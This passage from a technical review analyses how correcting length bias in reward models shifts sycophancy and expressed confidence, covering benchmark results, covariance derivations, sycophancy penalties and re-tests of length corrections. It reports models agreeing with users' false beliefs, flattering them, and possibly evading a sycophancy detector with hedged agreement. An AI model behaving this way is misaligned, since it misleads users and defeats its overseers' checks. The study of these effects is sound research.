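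The guide says that the setting preserves correctness and the quality of reasoning, but its only evidence is one response to each request at each setting. The examples can't reveal an effect on sycophancy or confidence, because no user states an opinion and nothing about the blue sky calls for hedging. A useful test would run the three settings on questions that the model often gets wrong, some of them with a mistaken suggestion from the user. Developers could do this easily, because they can use the setting to change length without changing the question.

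### Requests for brevity and confident users

The closest existing experiment is Phare, the benchmark in which requests for brevity made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation. Le Jeune and colleagues used 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish, based on satirical material. About half included one of four instructions to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words", and the rest included a neutral instruction or none. Using several versions of each instruction makes it less likely that the result depends on a single phrase.

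Le Jeune and colleagues also used Phare to test whether models are worse at correcting a falsehood when the user sounds sure of it. The 580 prompts contained conspiracy theories, invented diseases, urban legends and similar claims. The user sounded unsure in 227 prompts ("Could it be true that…") and confident or very confident in the other 353 ("I firmly believe that…"). The user's confidence made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at correcting the claim, by up to 15%.

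If giving in to a confident user and failing when asked to be brief had the same cause, the same models should be prone to both. Le Jeune and colleagues list the models that each test affected, so the two lists can be compared.

| | User's confidence had a significant effect | No significant effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Brevity had a significant effect** | DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version), Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
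| **No significant effect of brevity** | DeepSeek V3 (original version), Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

Six models appear on both lists. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, the expected number would be about 6.5 (11 × 10/17). Requests for brevity affected all three Claude models, but the user's confidence affected none of them. Sorting models by statistical significance is crude, and 17 models is a small sample, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected. But the results don't support the idea that a model that resists confident users will also stay accurate when it has to be brief.

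Phare's scoring makes both results harder to interpret. In the test of false claims, a model passes if it rejects the claim, expresses uncertainty or refuses to answer. In the misinformation test, it can pass by saying that it knows of no such event. A lower score could therefore reflect a change in what the model asserts, if it endorsed more falsehoods outright, or a change in expressed confidence, if it left out doubts it would otherwise have expressed. Sorting the failed answers by what each would have needed to pass might show which change is more common.

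Another problem with the test of the user's tone is that the confident prompts differ from the unsure ones in more than confidence. In one confident prompt, the user credits the claim to friends who are research scientists at prestigious universities. In another, the user says that all professionals now agree. These are appeals to authority, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models are much more likely to adopt a claim when its source seems credible. Most of the unsure prompts also ask whether the claim is true, while many of the confident ones only assert it. A model may just be better at checking a claim when asked to.

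### Turning a statement into a question

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute directly tested the difference between asking and asserting. They used GPT-5 to generate 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine on which reasonable people could disagree, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" Each question had ten matching statements. Two stated a position plainly, one for and one against. The other eight presented one of these positions as a belief or a conviction, held by either "I" or "the user".

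GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, in 150 to 200 words. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, then rated every answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum of 15. An ordered logistic regression estimated how much each condition raised or lowered the log-odds of an answer scoring above any given level, adjusting for topic, model, judge and answer length.

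Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy. The coefficient was −2.93 for questions and +0.59 for other prompts, a difference of 3.52, so the odds of scoring above any given level were about 34 times as high when the user did not ask a question. The median score across conditions was only 1 out of 15, so this large ratio describes mostly mild sycophancy.

Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy also increases with the user's certainty. The coefficient was −0.14 for plain statements, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. But "I believe that al dente pasta is preferable" is hardly a more certain claim than "Al dente pasta is preferable", and many speakers would use it as a weaker one. The belief wording adds a person who holds the view. Comparing "I believe" with "I am convinced" is a cleaner test of certainty, and that difference was reliable but very small, at 0.10, which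 raises the odds by about a tenth. Using "I" instead of "the user" also had a modest effect, with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.66 respectively.

The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy without asking users to change how they write. One instruction was to answer "without being sycophantic". Another was to rephrase the user's message as a question and then answer it. In a third arrangement, one model did the rephrasing and another saw only the resulting question. The last column gives the odds of a higher sycophancy score relative to the control condition, where the model just answered.

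| Arrangement | Coefficient | Odds compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| control | 1.13 | 1 |
| "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| one model rephrases and answers | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| one model rephrases, another answers | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a much smaller effect than any of these, reducing the odds by about a fifth.

The two-model arrangement works partly because the second model never receives the user's opinion, so it cannot adjust its answer to match. This would be a drawback if the rephrasing left out a good reason or a relevant fact that the user had supplied. More surprisingly, even when a single model had read the user's opinion, restating it as a question reduced sycophancy more than an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic. The experiment does not show why, but the instruction may be less effective because the model doesn't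 identify its agreement as sycophancy, whereas a question may give it a different task.

Longer answers were very slightly less sycophantic (a coefficient of −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to −0.005). The direction matches the Reddit answers that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, where endorsing the user took fewer words. However, nearly all the answers should fall between 150 and 200 words, a range too narrow to tell us much about one-line replies. This limit rules out length as the explanation for the drop in sycophancy, but it also prevents the model from writing more or less in response to the new instruction, so the experiment can't show whether rephrasing would normally make answers longer.

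It also leaves open what happens to confidence. A model asked whether al dente pasta is better may explain that it depends on taste, and that answer would score low on all five signs of sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues warn that rephrasing could be misused to produce evasive answers where people need clear guidance, and that its effect on factual accuracy still needs testing. Their questions had no agreed answers, so they could not measure whether a less sycophantic reply was more accurate or just less committed.

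### What instructions can reveal about training

These experiments have an advantage over comparisons between successive models because the weights stay the same. When the researchers change only the instruction and sample enough answers, the instruction must have caused any difference. They can also test commercial models that they cannot retrain.

Experiments that change only the instructions can't predict the result of training. An instruction s changes the input, so the model samples from π(y | s, x) instead of π(y | x), but π itself stays the same. The result shows how the model already responds when someone asks it to be brief or frank, which depends on the examples of brief and frank writing it has learned from. Training changes π, and the new behaviour depends on which answers earn the most reward.

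A length penalty in training and an instruction to be brief can therefore shorten answers equally but affect sycophancy differently. Suppose that out of 100 replies to mistaken users, 10 are short and agree, 10 are short and correct the user, 10 are long and agree, and 70 are long and correct the user. If training with a length penalty eliminated the long replies and kept the short ones in their original proportions, the share that agree would rise from 20% to 50%. If the same model were instead told to be brief, it might condense its long corrections into short ones, and the share would stay at 20%. It might also do worse, as many models did in Phare.

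The same difference limits how far Phare's results apply to the accuracy that Lamparth and colleagues' policy lost under a length penalty. A model that gives wrong answers when told to be brief may answer correctly once the instruction is removed, but the trained policy gave more wrong answers without any such instruction.

Tests of an instruction may also underestimate the effects of training. OpenAI says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does, which is one reason it trained GPT-5 against sycophancy after first trying a new prompt on GPT-4o. A weak instruction might reduce sycophancy slightly without changing length or confidence, while training strong enough to remove most of the sycophancy could change all three. A developer who finds no side effects from an instruction still has to check for them after training.

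## Why reducing one behaviour can raise or lower another

If a developer stops rewarding long answers, the trained model may sound more or less confident than before. The direction depends on the covariance between length and confidence in the answers the model already writes. If its long answers are mostly hedged, rewarding length also favours hedging, so removing that reward makes the model sound more confident. The effect reverses if its long answers are mostly confident.

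Two other mechanisms can add to this effect or offset it. A reward model retrained to ignore length may give more weight to agreement if agreeing answers in its training data were often long. Pressure to be brief can also lead a model to drop hedges and corrections, because they take up words.

### Covariance in the policy's answers

Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means more pressure from the reward. The optimal policy is then

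π_η(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(η),

where Z(η) is the average of exp(ηr) over the reference policy's answers. If φ measures some behaviour, such as length, its average under this policy is

E_η[φ] = E_ref[φ · exp(ηr)] / E_ref[exp(ηr)].

Differentiating with respect to η brings down a factor of r inside each average, and the quotient rule gives

dE_η[φ]/dη = E_η[φr] − E_η[φ] · E_η[r] = Cov_η(φ, r).

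If the answers a policy currently writes to a prompt score higher when they show more of a behaviour, for whatever reason, that behaviour becomes more common as optimisation pressure grows. Shapira and colleagues prove this identity and apply it to sycophancy, but it holds for any bounded measure of behaviour.

Suppose the reward is c₁ · length + c₂ · confidence. The covariance between confidence and reward is then

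c₁ · Cov(length, confidence) + c₂ · Var(confidence),

so a reward for length changes confidence whenever the two covary. If both follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, with covariance matrix Σ, training shifts their averages without changing Σ. The covariance with the reward is therefore Σc at every level of pressure, and adding it up from η = 0 to 1/β gives a total shift of Σc/β.

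The table shows the results for β = 1, variances of 1 and c = (1, 0.5), so the reward favours length twice as strongly as confidence. Each pair gives the shift in length, then confidence, in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Both rewarded | Length reward removed | Effect of the fix on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.75, 0 | −0.25, +0.5 | rises by 0.5 |
| 0 | +1, +0.5 | 0, +0.5 | none |
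| +0.5 | +1.25, +1 | +0.25, +0.5 | falls by 0.5 |

After the fix, confidence ends at +0.5 in every row, because only the reward for confidence still affects it. Before the fix, the length reward's effect on confidence differed between rows. With a correlation of −0.5, it exactly cancelled the reward for confidence, so a developer who checked confidence before the fix would have seen no problem.

Making a model express less confidence can make its answers longer or shorter. Each hedge adds words, but the models that Hosking and colleagues told to sound cautious wrote less overall. The direction of the effect may well differ between models and kinds of question.

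### Whether a fix frees pressure

Lamparth and colleagues say their length penalty frees optimisation pressure, which then moves to confidence. The changes in the table can be explained without such a transfer. The reward for confidence stays at 0.5 per unit after the fix, and in the last row confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues also model a fix mathematically, by subtracting length's contribution from the reward. They prove that this leaves the weights of the other features unchanged, as measured on the data used to estimate those weights.

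The classification of outcomes also covers changes in either direction. A length fix that lowered confidence without improving true quality would count as bias substitution, even if it made an overconfident model less so.

When the strength of selection is fixed, reducing the pressure on one feature can increase the pressure on others. Best-of-N always keeps one answer out of N, so if length no longer affects the choice, the remaining features affect it more. The next table repeats the example for N = 16, where the best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

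| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in confidence, both rewarded | Shift in confidence, length reward removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.77 |
| 0 | +0.79 | +1.77 |
| +0.5 | +1.33 | +1.77 |

Confidence now rises in every row, including the one where it fell under a fixed β. The example exaggerates the effect because confidence is the only thing left in the reward. If the reward also included an uncorrelated measure of quality with a weight of 1, confidence would again fall in the last row, from 1.07 to 0.79.

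GRPO can behave similarly because its original form divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation. Removing one source of variation in the reward then magnifies the others. But a penalty adds a term to the reward, which can increase the variation. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, answers grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty, so the reward model probably had no strong preference for length to cancel. A penalty of 0.08 points per token may well have widened the spread of rewards. Rescaling would then have weakened the reward for confidence rather than strengthened it.

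These formulas predict the direction of a change better than its size. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that value, a one-point lead in reward would multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰ in the optimal policy. Even at the highest penalty, their policies shortened answers by only 34 tokens, so they were far from that optimum. The covariance can also change during training. For example, once a policy stops hedging, hedges no longer link length to confidence.

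### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out the case where the behaviour is agreement with a user's false belief, which an answer either shows or doesn't. Let p be the share of agreeing answers under the reference policy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among the rest. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

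p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Sycophancy therefore grows on a prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy nearly always corrects the user, so there is little sycophancy to amplify in a model with high confidence in the facts.

Under weak pressure, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user, and 90% of these score 0 while the remaining 10% are excellent and score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.3), and with β = 2 their share rises to 55%. As pressure increases, their share falls to 48% at β = 1 and 15% at β = 0.5, because the excellent corrections become much more likely. The direction of a side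 effect can reverse in the same way, so a result from light training may not hold for heavy training.

The gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from raters' choices, but agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Suppose 85% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 15% are so obsequious that they win only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 52% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.10, so the reward model scores them lower on average than corrections.

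Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe a mistake the prompt contains. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training came from the users who wrote the prompts, so the conjecture would fit that case, but OpenAI has published no test of it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

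This supports the covariance account, but it is not a demanding test, because the same kind of score both defined the two groups of prompts and selected the answers. The gap still predicted the direction when the candidate answers came from a different model, which is more informative. A PPO-trained version of the policy was more sycophantic than the supervised version on the full set of prompts, even though corrections scored higher on most of them. The share of prompts where corrections score higher can't predict the overall change alone, because the change also depends on the size of each gap and on how often the policy agreed to begin with.

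A reward model may also score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones for reasons other than agreement. A model wrote the two sets of answers under instructions to endorse or to correct, and such instructions can change length and tone as well as stance. If the agreeing answers are shorter and more assured, the difference in scores includes any reward or penalty for brevity and assurance. A developer could then change the amount of sycophancy by correcting a length bias, without changing any reward for agreement.

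### The smallest correction for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ* = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀)).

Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce.

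This correction could affect the length of replies, as the earlier example shows. In that example, most agreeing replies were short and most replies that corrected the user were long. The reward gave one point for agreeing and one for being long, with β = 1. The table adds three possible fixes.

| Reward | Replies that agree | Replies that are long |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 40% | 50% |
| one point for each | 55% | 64% |
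| point for length removed | 64% | 40% |
| point for agreeing removed | 31% | 73% |
| smallest correction (λ* = 0.59) | 40% | 70% |

Removing the reward for length makes this policy more sycophantic, because that reward had favoured its long replies correcting the user. Removing the reward for agreement makes it wordier, because that reward had favoured its short, agreeing replies. The smallest correction is less than the full point because the reward for length already discourages agreement. If the agreeing replies had been longer than the others, removing either reward would have reduced both sycophancy and verbosity.

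The correction subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing reply, so it changes the balance between agreeing and correcting replies but not the mix within either group. Its effect on average length is therefore the change in the share of agreeing replies multiplied by the difference in average length between the two groups. The same calculation works for confidence. A developer could estimate both side effects from answers the uncorrected model has already written, as long as real training stays close to the optimum.

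Even the corrected model closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected one may differ from it in length and confidence, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish a change in stance from a change in tone. Shapira and colleagues leave testing whether their correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder penalties do to future work.

The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. If a detector mostly recognised confident agreement, the model could avoid the penalty with responses such as "That sounds right, though I'm not entirely sure." Measured sycophancy and expressed confidence would both fall while the user still received the wrong answer. This scenario is a conjecture, but any penalty that depends on a classifier creates some incentive to evade the classifier.

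The penalty can also be set separately for each prompt or once for all prompts. Setting it for each prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. A single value only holds agreement steady on average, so it will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

### Refitting the reward model without length

Subtracting a term from a finished reward model leaves the other weights in the reward unchanged, as the fixes so far have assumed. Training a new reward model may change those weights too.

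Suppose the raters' choices fit the score 0.4 · length + 0.3 · agreement, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation in the training data is 0.5. If a developer refits the score using agreement alone, the best linear guess of length is 0.5 · agreement. The missing 0.4 · length therefore adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to agreement's weight, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

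Its effect on the policy depends on a second correlation, between length and agreement in the policy's own answers. The table gives the resulting shift in agreement when β = 1.

| Reward | Weight on agreement | Shift in agreement, policy correlation +0.5 | Shift in agreement, policy correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| length subtracted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| refitted without length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

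When the policy's correlation matches that of the training data, refitting does not change agreement. The refitted weight includes the effect of everything correlated with agreement in the data, including the reward for length. The original reward already had the same total effect, so refitting cancels the benefit that subtraction would have had. When the two correlations have opposite signs, as in the last column, agreement rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Half of that increase comes from the policy's covariance and half from the larger weight.

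A developer can keep the reward model from giving agreement more weight as a stand-in for length by comparing answers of equal length, because length then no longer differs within a pair. Removing length from the reward model's inputs or features is riskier than balancing the data in this way, although both might reasonably be called "length debiasing".

The example uses a linear fit with two named features, whereas a real reward model learns thousands of unnamed ones. The same problem can arise there, but none of the experiments covered so far compared a reward model's weights before and after retraining without length. Beigi and colleagues found a lower rate of sycophancy with ODIN. A larger weight on agreement would be expected to raise that rate, but weaker optimisation could have hidden the effect.

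The regression by Sharma and colleagues left out length, which also complicates the evidence on raters. If raters liked length for its own sake, the regression would have attributed some of that preference to other properties that long replies tended to have. The weights on agreement and authoritativeness could therefore be slightly too high or too low.

### Hedges and corrections take up words

A length penalty directly rewards a policy for deleting its hedges, as Lamparth and colleagues propose, but it can penalise a correction far more than a hedge. Answers that endorsed the Reddit posts were 125 characters shorter than other answers, or roughly 31 tokens at four characters per token. Under the strongest penalty in their training experiment, 0.08 points per token, an answer that criticises the poster would need a reward-model score about 2.5 points higher to match one that approves.

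A length penalty could make a model more sycophantic about personal disputes but less so under mild pushback, where giving in probably takes more words than standing firm. Lamparth and colleagues found no consistent change under mild pushback, the only one of these cases they measured in their trained policies, so the prediction about disputes remains untested.

This mechanism can operate without a reward model. An instruction to be brief also leaves less room for a correction, which may be why such instructions made many models worse at resisting misinformation in Phare. The reverse also holds, since a model that learns to correct its users or express doubt will probably write more, and a developer who then shortens its answers could undo part of the improvement.

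### Effects that spread between prompts

The covariance identity applies to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its answers to others. Lamparth and colleagues trained on general requests and then measured stated confidence on trivia questions with a different format. The covariance between length and confidence in answers to the training prompts can't by itself explain a change on the trivia questions, because what the policy learned also had to carry over to them.

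A formula from evolutionary biology makes the missing part easier to see. The Price equation, as given in *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023), splits the change in a trait's average over one generation into two terms:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄,

where w is the fitness of each subpopulation, w̄ is average fitness and Δz is the change in the trait within a subpopulation. If answers take the place of subpopulations and exp(r/β) the place of fitness, the first term is the covariance effect. In the pasta example with β = 1, agreeing answers have a fitness of e and corrections a fitness of 1. Average fitness is 1.34, the covariance is 0.27, and their ratio is 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40% agreement.

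The second term of the Price equation is zero in the formula for the optimal policy because an answer keeps its length and stance however common it becomes. Training also causes a different kind of change, because the model uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding a terse answer to one question alters its answers to others. The Price equation doesn't describe this process, so the comparison is only an analogy, but it shows why training may do more than select among existing answers.

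*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training pipelines. Its main purpose is to trace the causes of misaligned traits. A similar measurement of training with a length penalty might show how much of a rise in confidence came from the penalty and how much from the original reward.

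Effects between prompts matter most in Ma and colleagues' training against sycophancy, where rewarding a model for resisting baseless pressure also made it reject good evidence in other conversations. Selecting among answers to the pressure prompts can produce that result only if the model treats the two situations alike. Ma and colleagues found an overlap between the relevant neurons, which suggests that it partly does.

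### The cases compared

In most of the cases below, researchers measured a change in behaviour but not the covariance or reward weights that might explain it. The last column shows which explanations were tested and which are conjectures.

| What changed | How other behaviours moved | Possible explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger best-of-N selection (Shapira and colleagues) | Sycophancy rose where agreeing answers scored higher on average and fell where corrections did | Covariance with the reward | Tested, for sycophancy only |
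| Length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | Stated confidence rose slightly; flip rates showed no consistent change | Covariance, or deleted hedges, with carry-over to trivia questions | Conjecture |
| Training on a sycophancy task (Beigi and colleagues) | Length exploitation rose by 27 points | Covariance, or a direct reward for length | Conjecture |
| Reward gated by a sycophancy Auditor (Beigi and colleagues) | Average answer was 178 tokens, against 347 under ordinary PPO | Covariance, or smaller rewards overall | Conjecture; an Auditor for code gaming also shortened answers |
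| Length separated from the reward with ODIN (Beigi and colleagues) | Sycophancy was 52%, against 72% under ordinary PPO | Covariance, or weaker optimisation | Conjecture; helpfulness also fell |
| Training on warmer replies (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Models affirmed more false beliefs and wrote less | Corrections take up words, or models copied the length of the examples | Conjecture; no reward model involved |
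| Training only to resist pressure (Ma and colleagues) | Models often made fewer corrections based on evidence | Carry-over between prompts | Partly supported by overlapping neurons |
| Instruction to be brief (Le Jeune and colleagues) | 11 of 17 models became worse at resisting misinformation | Corrections take up words | Conjecture; no training involved |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Sycophancy rose; OpenAI published no figures for length or confidence | Several changes to the reward at once | OpenAI's early assessment |

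## How to test a fix for its effects on the other behaviours

Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 can show that a corrected reward model no longer favours length, but because they use a fixed set of answers, they can't show how a policy trained on the corrected scores will behave. The side effects depend on the answers the policy writes.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any bias other than the target changed.

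| True quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| rises | success | success with side effects |
| stays the same | no effect | bias substitution (neutral) |
| falls | overcorrection | bias substitution (harmful) |

A feature counts as a bias here only if changing it, with the other features held constant, doesn't affect true quality. Length may not qualify, because a longer answer can be more complete. If researchers decide that length matters for quality, a sycophancy fix that makes answers longer can still count as a clean success. Whether a fix earns that label therefore depends on a judgement about each feature, and the measured changes are more informative than the label.

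### Why a benchmark can't separate them

In the first of two theorems, Lamparth and colleagues show that a fix can produce identical results on a fixed benchmark and still have four different outcomes, depending on the reference policy. They prove it by constructing an example. Suppose every answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward model adds the three together, but only quality matters. The fix removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the benchmark's answers, but in the reference policies' answers length is correlated with the other two to different degrees. The table shows what the fix does when β = 1.

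| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | success with side effects |
| C | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The benchmark's answers, their true quality and both versions of the reward model are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is the same too. Adding sycophancy questions to the benchmark would not change this. Policy C becomes less confident. If its correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, it would instead become more confident by the same amount, and the outcome would still be harmful substitution.

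The theorem shows that a benchmark can mislead, not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Benchmarks are therefore useful for choosing a reward model, but these correlations don't measure how well they predict side effects.

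A developer who knows β can get around the theorem if the benchmark's answers come from the reference policy. Weighting each answer by exp(r/β) then estimates how the optimal policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, when a few rare answers carry nearly all the weight.

Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the spread of the scores, which affect training in the same way as a change in β. Removing a bias usually changes the spread. With the numbers in one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, removing length raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had been offsetting the other features. Training on the corrected scores without rescaling them to the original spread has the same effect as lowering β by a fifth. A rise in confidence after such a fix might therefore come partly from the wider spread.

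### What to measure instead

The second theorem shows that measuring true quality and every other bias in both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these quantities. The theorem adds little to these definitions, and the difficulty is in getting the measurements.

True quality is the hardest to measure. If Lamparth and colleagues had used only MMLU, they would have missed the fall in quality under their length penalty, which appeared only on TriviaQA. A judge model that scores answers the same way as the reward model would be even worse, since it would give high scores to whatever the policy had learned to exploit.

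A test that covers only length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a shift to needless refusals or heavy formatting. Averages can also hide changes in the behaviours it does cover. If a model becomes more sure of its wrong answers and less sure of its right ones by the same amount, its mean confidence may stay the same while its AUROC falls.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that, when data are limited, a change should count only if it exceeds its margin of error. A small study has wide margins, so under this rule it is likely to report no side effects. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a change would matter, and to claim that a behaviour stayed the same only if the confidence interval excludes a change of that size. Testing several behaviours creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm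 is about 14%.

### Two length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published length corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, looking at the answers that the corrected models select. One correction was Fein and colleagues' projection method. The other, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length across a whole set of answers and subtracts it from the scores. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 maths problems from GSM8K.

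Researchers can correlate score with length in such data in two ways. A pooled correlation uses all the answers to all the prompts. A within-prompt correlation uses only answers to the same prompt, and researchers then average it over prompts. The two correlations can differ completely, as in this example.

| Prompt | Length of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| first | 20 words | 3 |
| first | 40 words | 5 |
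| second | 60 words | 2 |
| second | 80 words | 4 |

The pooled correlation between length and score is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores higher. The within-prompt correlation is therefore 1, and best-of-2 would pick the longer answer both times. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one because best-of-N and RLHF respond to differences between answers to the same prompt.

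On AlpacaEval, the curve-fitting correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. These averages ignore the sign, and the table shows that several signs changed. The table also gives the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the corrected reward model's choices to the uncorrected model's.

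| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After projection | After curve fitting | Win rate, projection | Win rate, curve fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
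| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Curve fitting turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. This is probably because some prompts attract answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. The curve treats that difference between prompts as an effect of length, so subtracting the curve penalises longer answers to every prompt. On the maths problems, the four newer reward models ended up with a preference for longer answers that was stronger than their original preference for either longer or shorter ones. This may be because hard problems tend to draw long solutions that are wrong and score poorly. AllenAI's model picked a correct solution 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after.

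On AlpacaEval, the projection method brought the within-prompt correlation with length closer to zero in all five models, and the win rate rose above 50% in four. It did worse than curve fitting for AllenAI's model, so a smaller correlation did not guarantee better choices.

The re-test is convincing evidence that a pooled correlation can hide a remaining or reversed bias. It is weaker evidence that curve fitting lowers quality, because the win rates differ from 50% by less than 2 points and the adjusted win rate still depends somewhat on length. Lamparth and colleagues also used the correction at only one strength. They did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so they can't tell whether overcorrection or substitution caused the losses.

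### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and asked what evidence each had reported.

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other biases were not adequately measured | 12 |
| Effect on quality not isolated or not measured | 13 |

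The five cases in the first row do not mean that five methods failed. Two come from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test, and one of those is the projection method, which helped four of five reward models. The third is a baseline that another method was meant to improve on. It balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data, and a judge preferred the resulting policy 25% of the time and the uncorrected one 45%. In the fourth, a length penalty added to DPO lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from about 56% to 45% at one setting of β. The fifth also balanced lengths, and on one dataset the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

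Three of the twelve works in the second row tracked length after training, and one of them also tracked refusals. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in the third row, had the opposite gap. They subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward and showed that best-of-32 sampling then selected less sycophantic feedback, but they did not report the quality of that feedback.

None of the 30 works therefore proves that its fix worked without side effects. Most predate the standard that Lamparth and colleagues apply. Missing measurements are not evidence of harm, so some of these fixes may well have had no side effects.

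### Fixes aimed at several biases

A developer could try to avoid substitution by correcting several biases at once. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, DIR, and test it on length, sycophancy and formatting. DIR uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Unlike correlation, which can be zero even when two quantities are related, mutual information is zero only when they are independent. For example, if a reward model gave its highest scores to answers of medium length, the correlation between length and score might be zero even though length affected the score.

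DIR trains a second, small network to guess a bias attribute, such as which of two answers is longer, from the reward model's hidden states. The reward model is trained to predict the raters' choices while making this guess harder. The penalty is the average log-probability that the small network gives to the true attribute, minus the average it gives to attributes taken from the whole batch. If either answer is equally likely to be the longer one and the network gives the truth a probability of 90%, the penalty is

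ln 0.9 − (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2 = 1.10.

At 50% the penalty is zero, because the hidden states no longer reveal which answer is longer.

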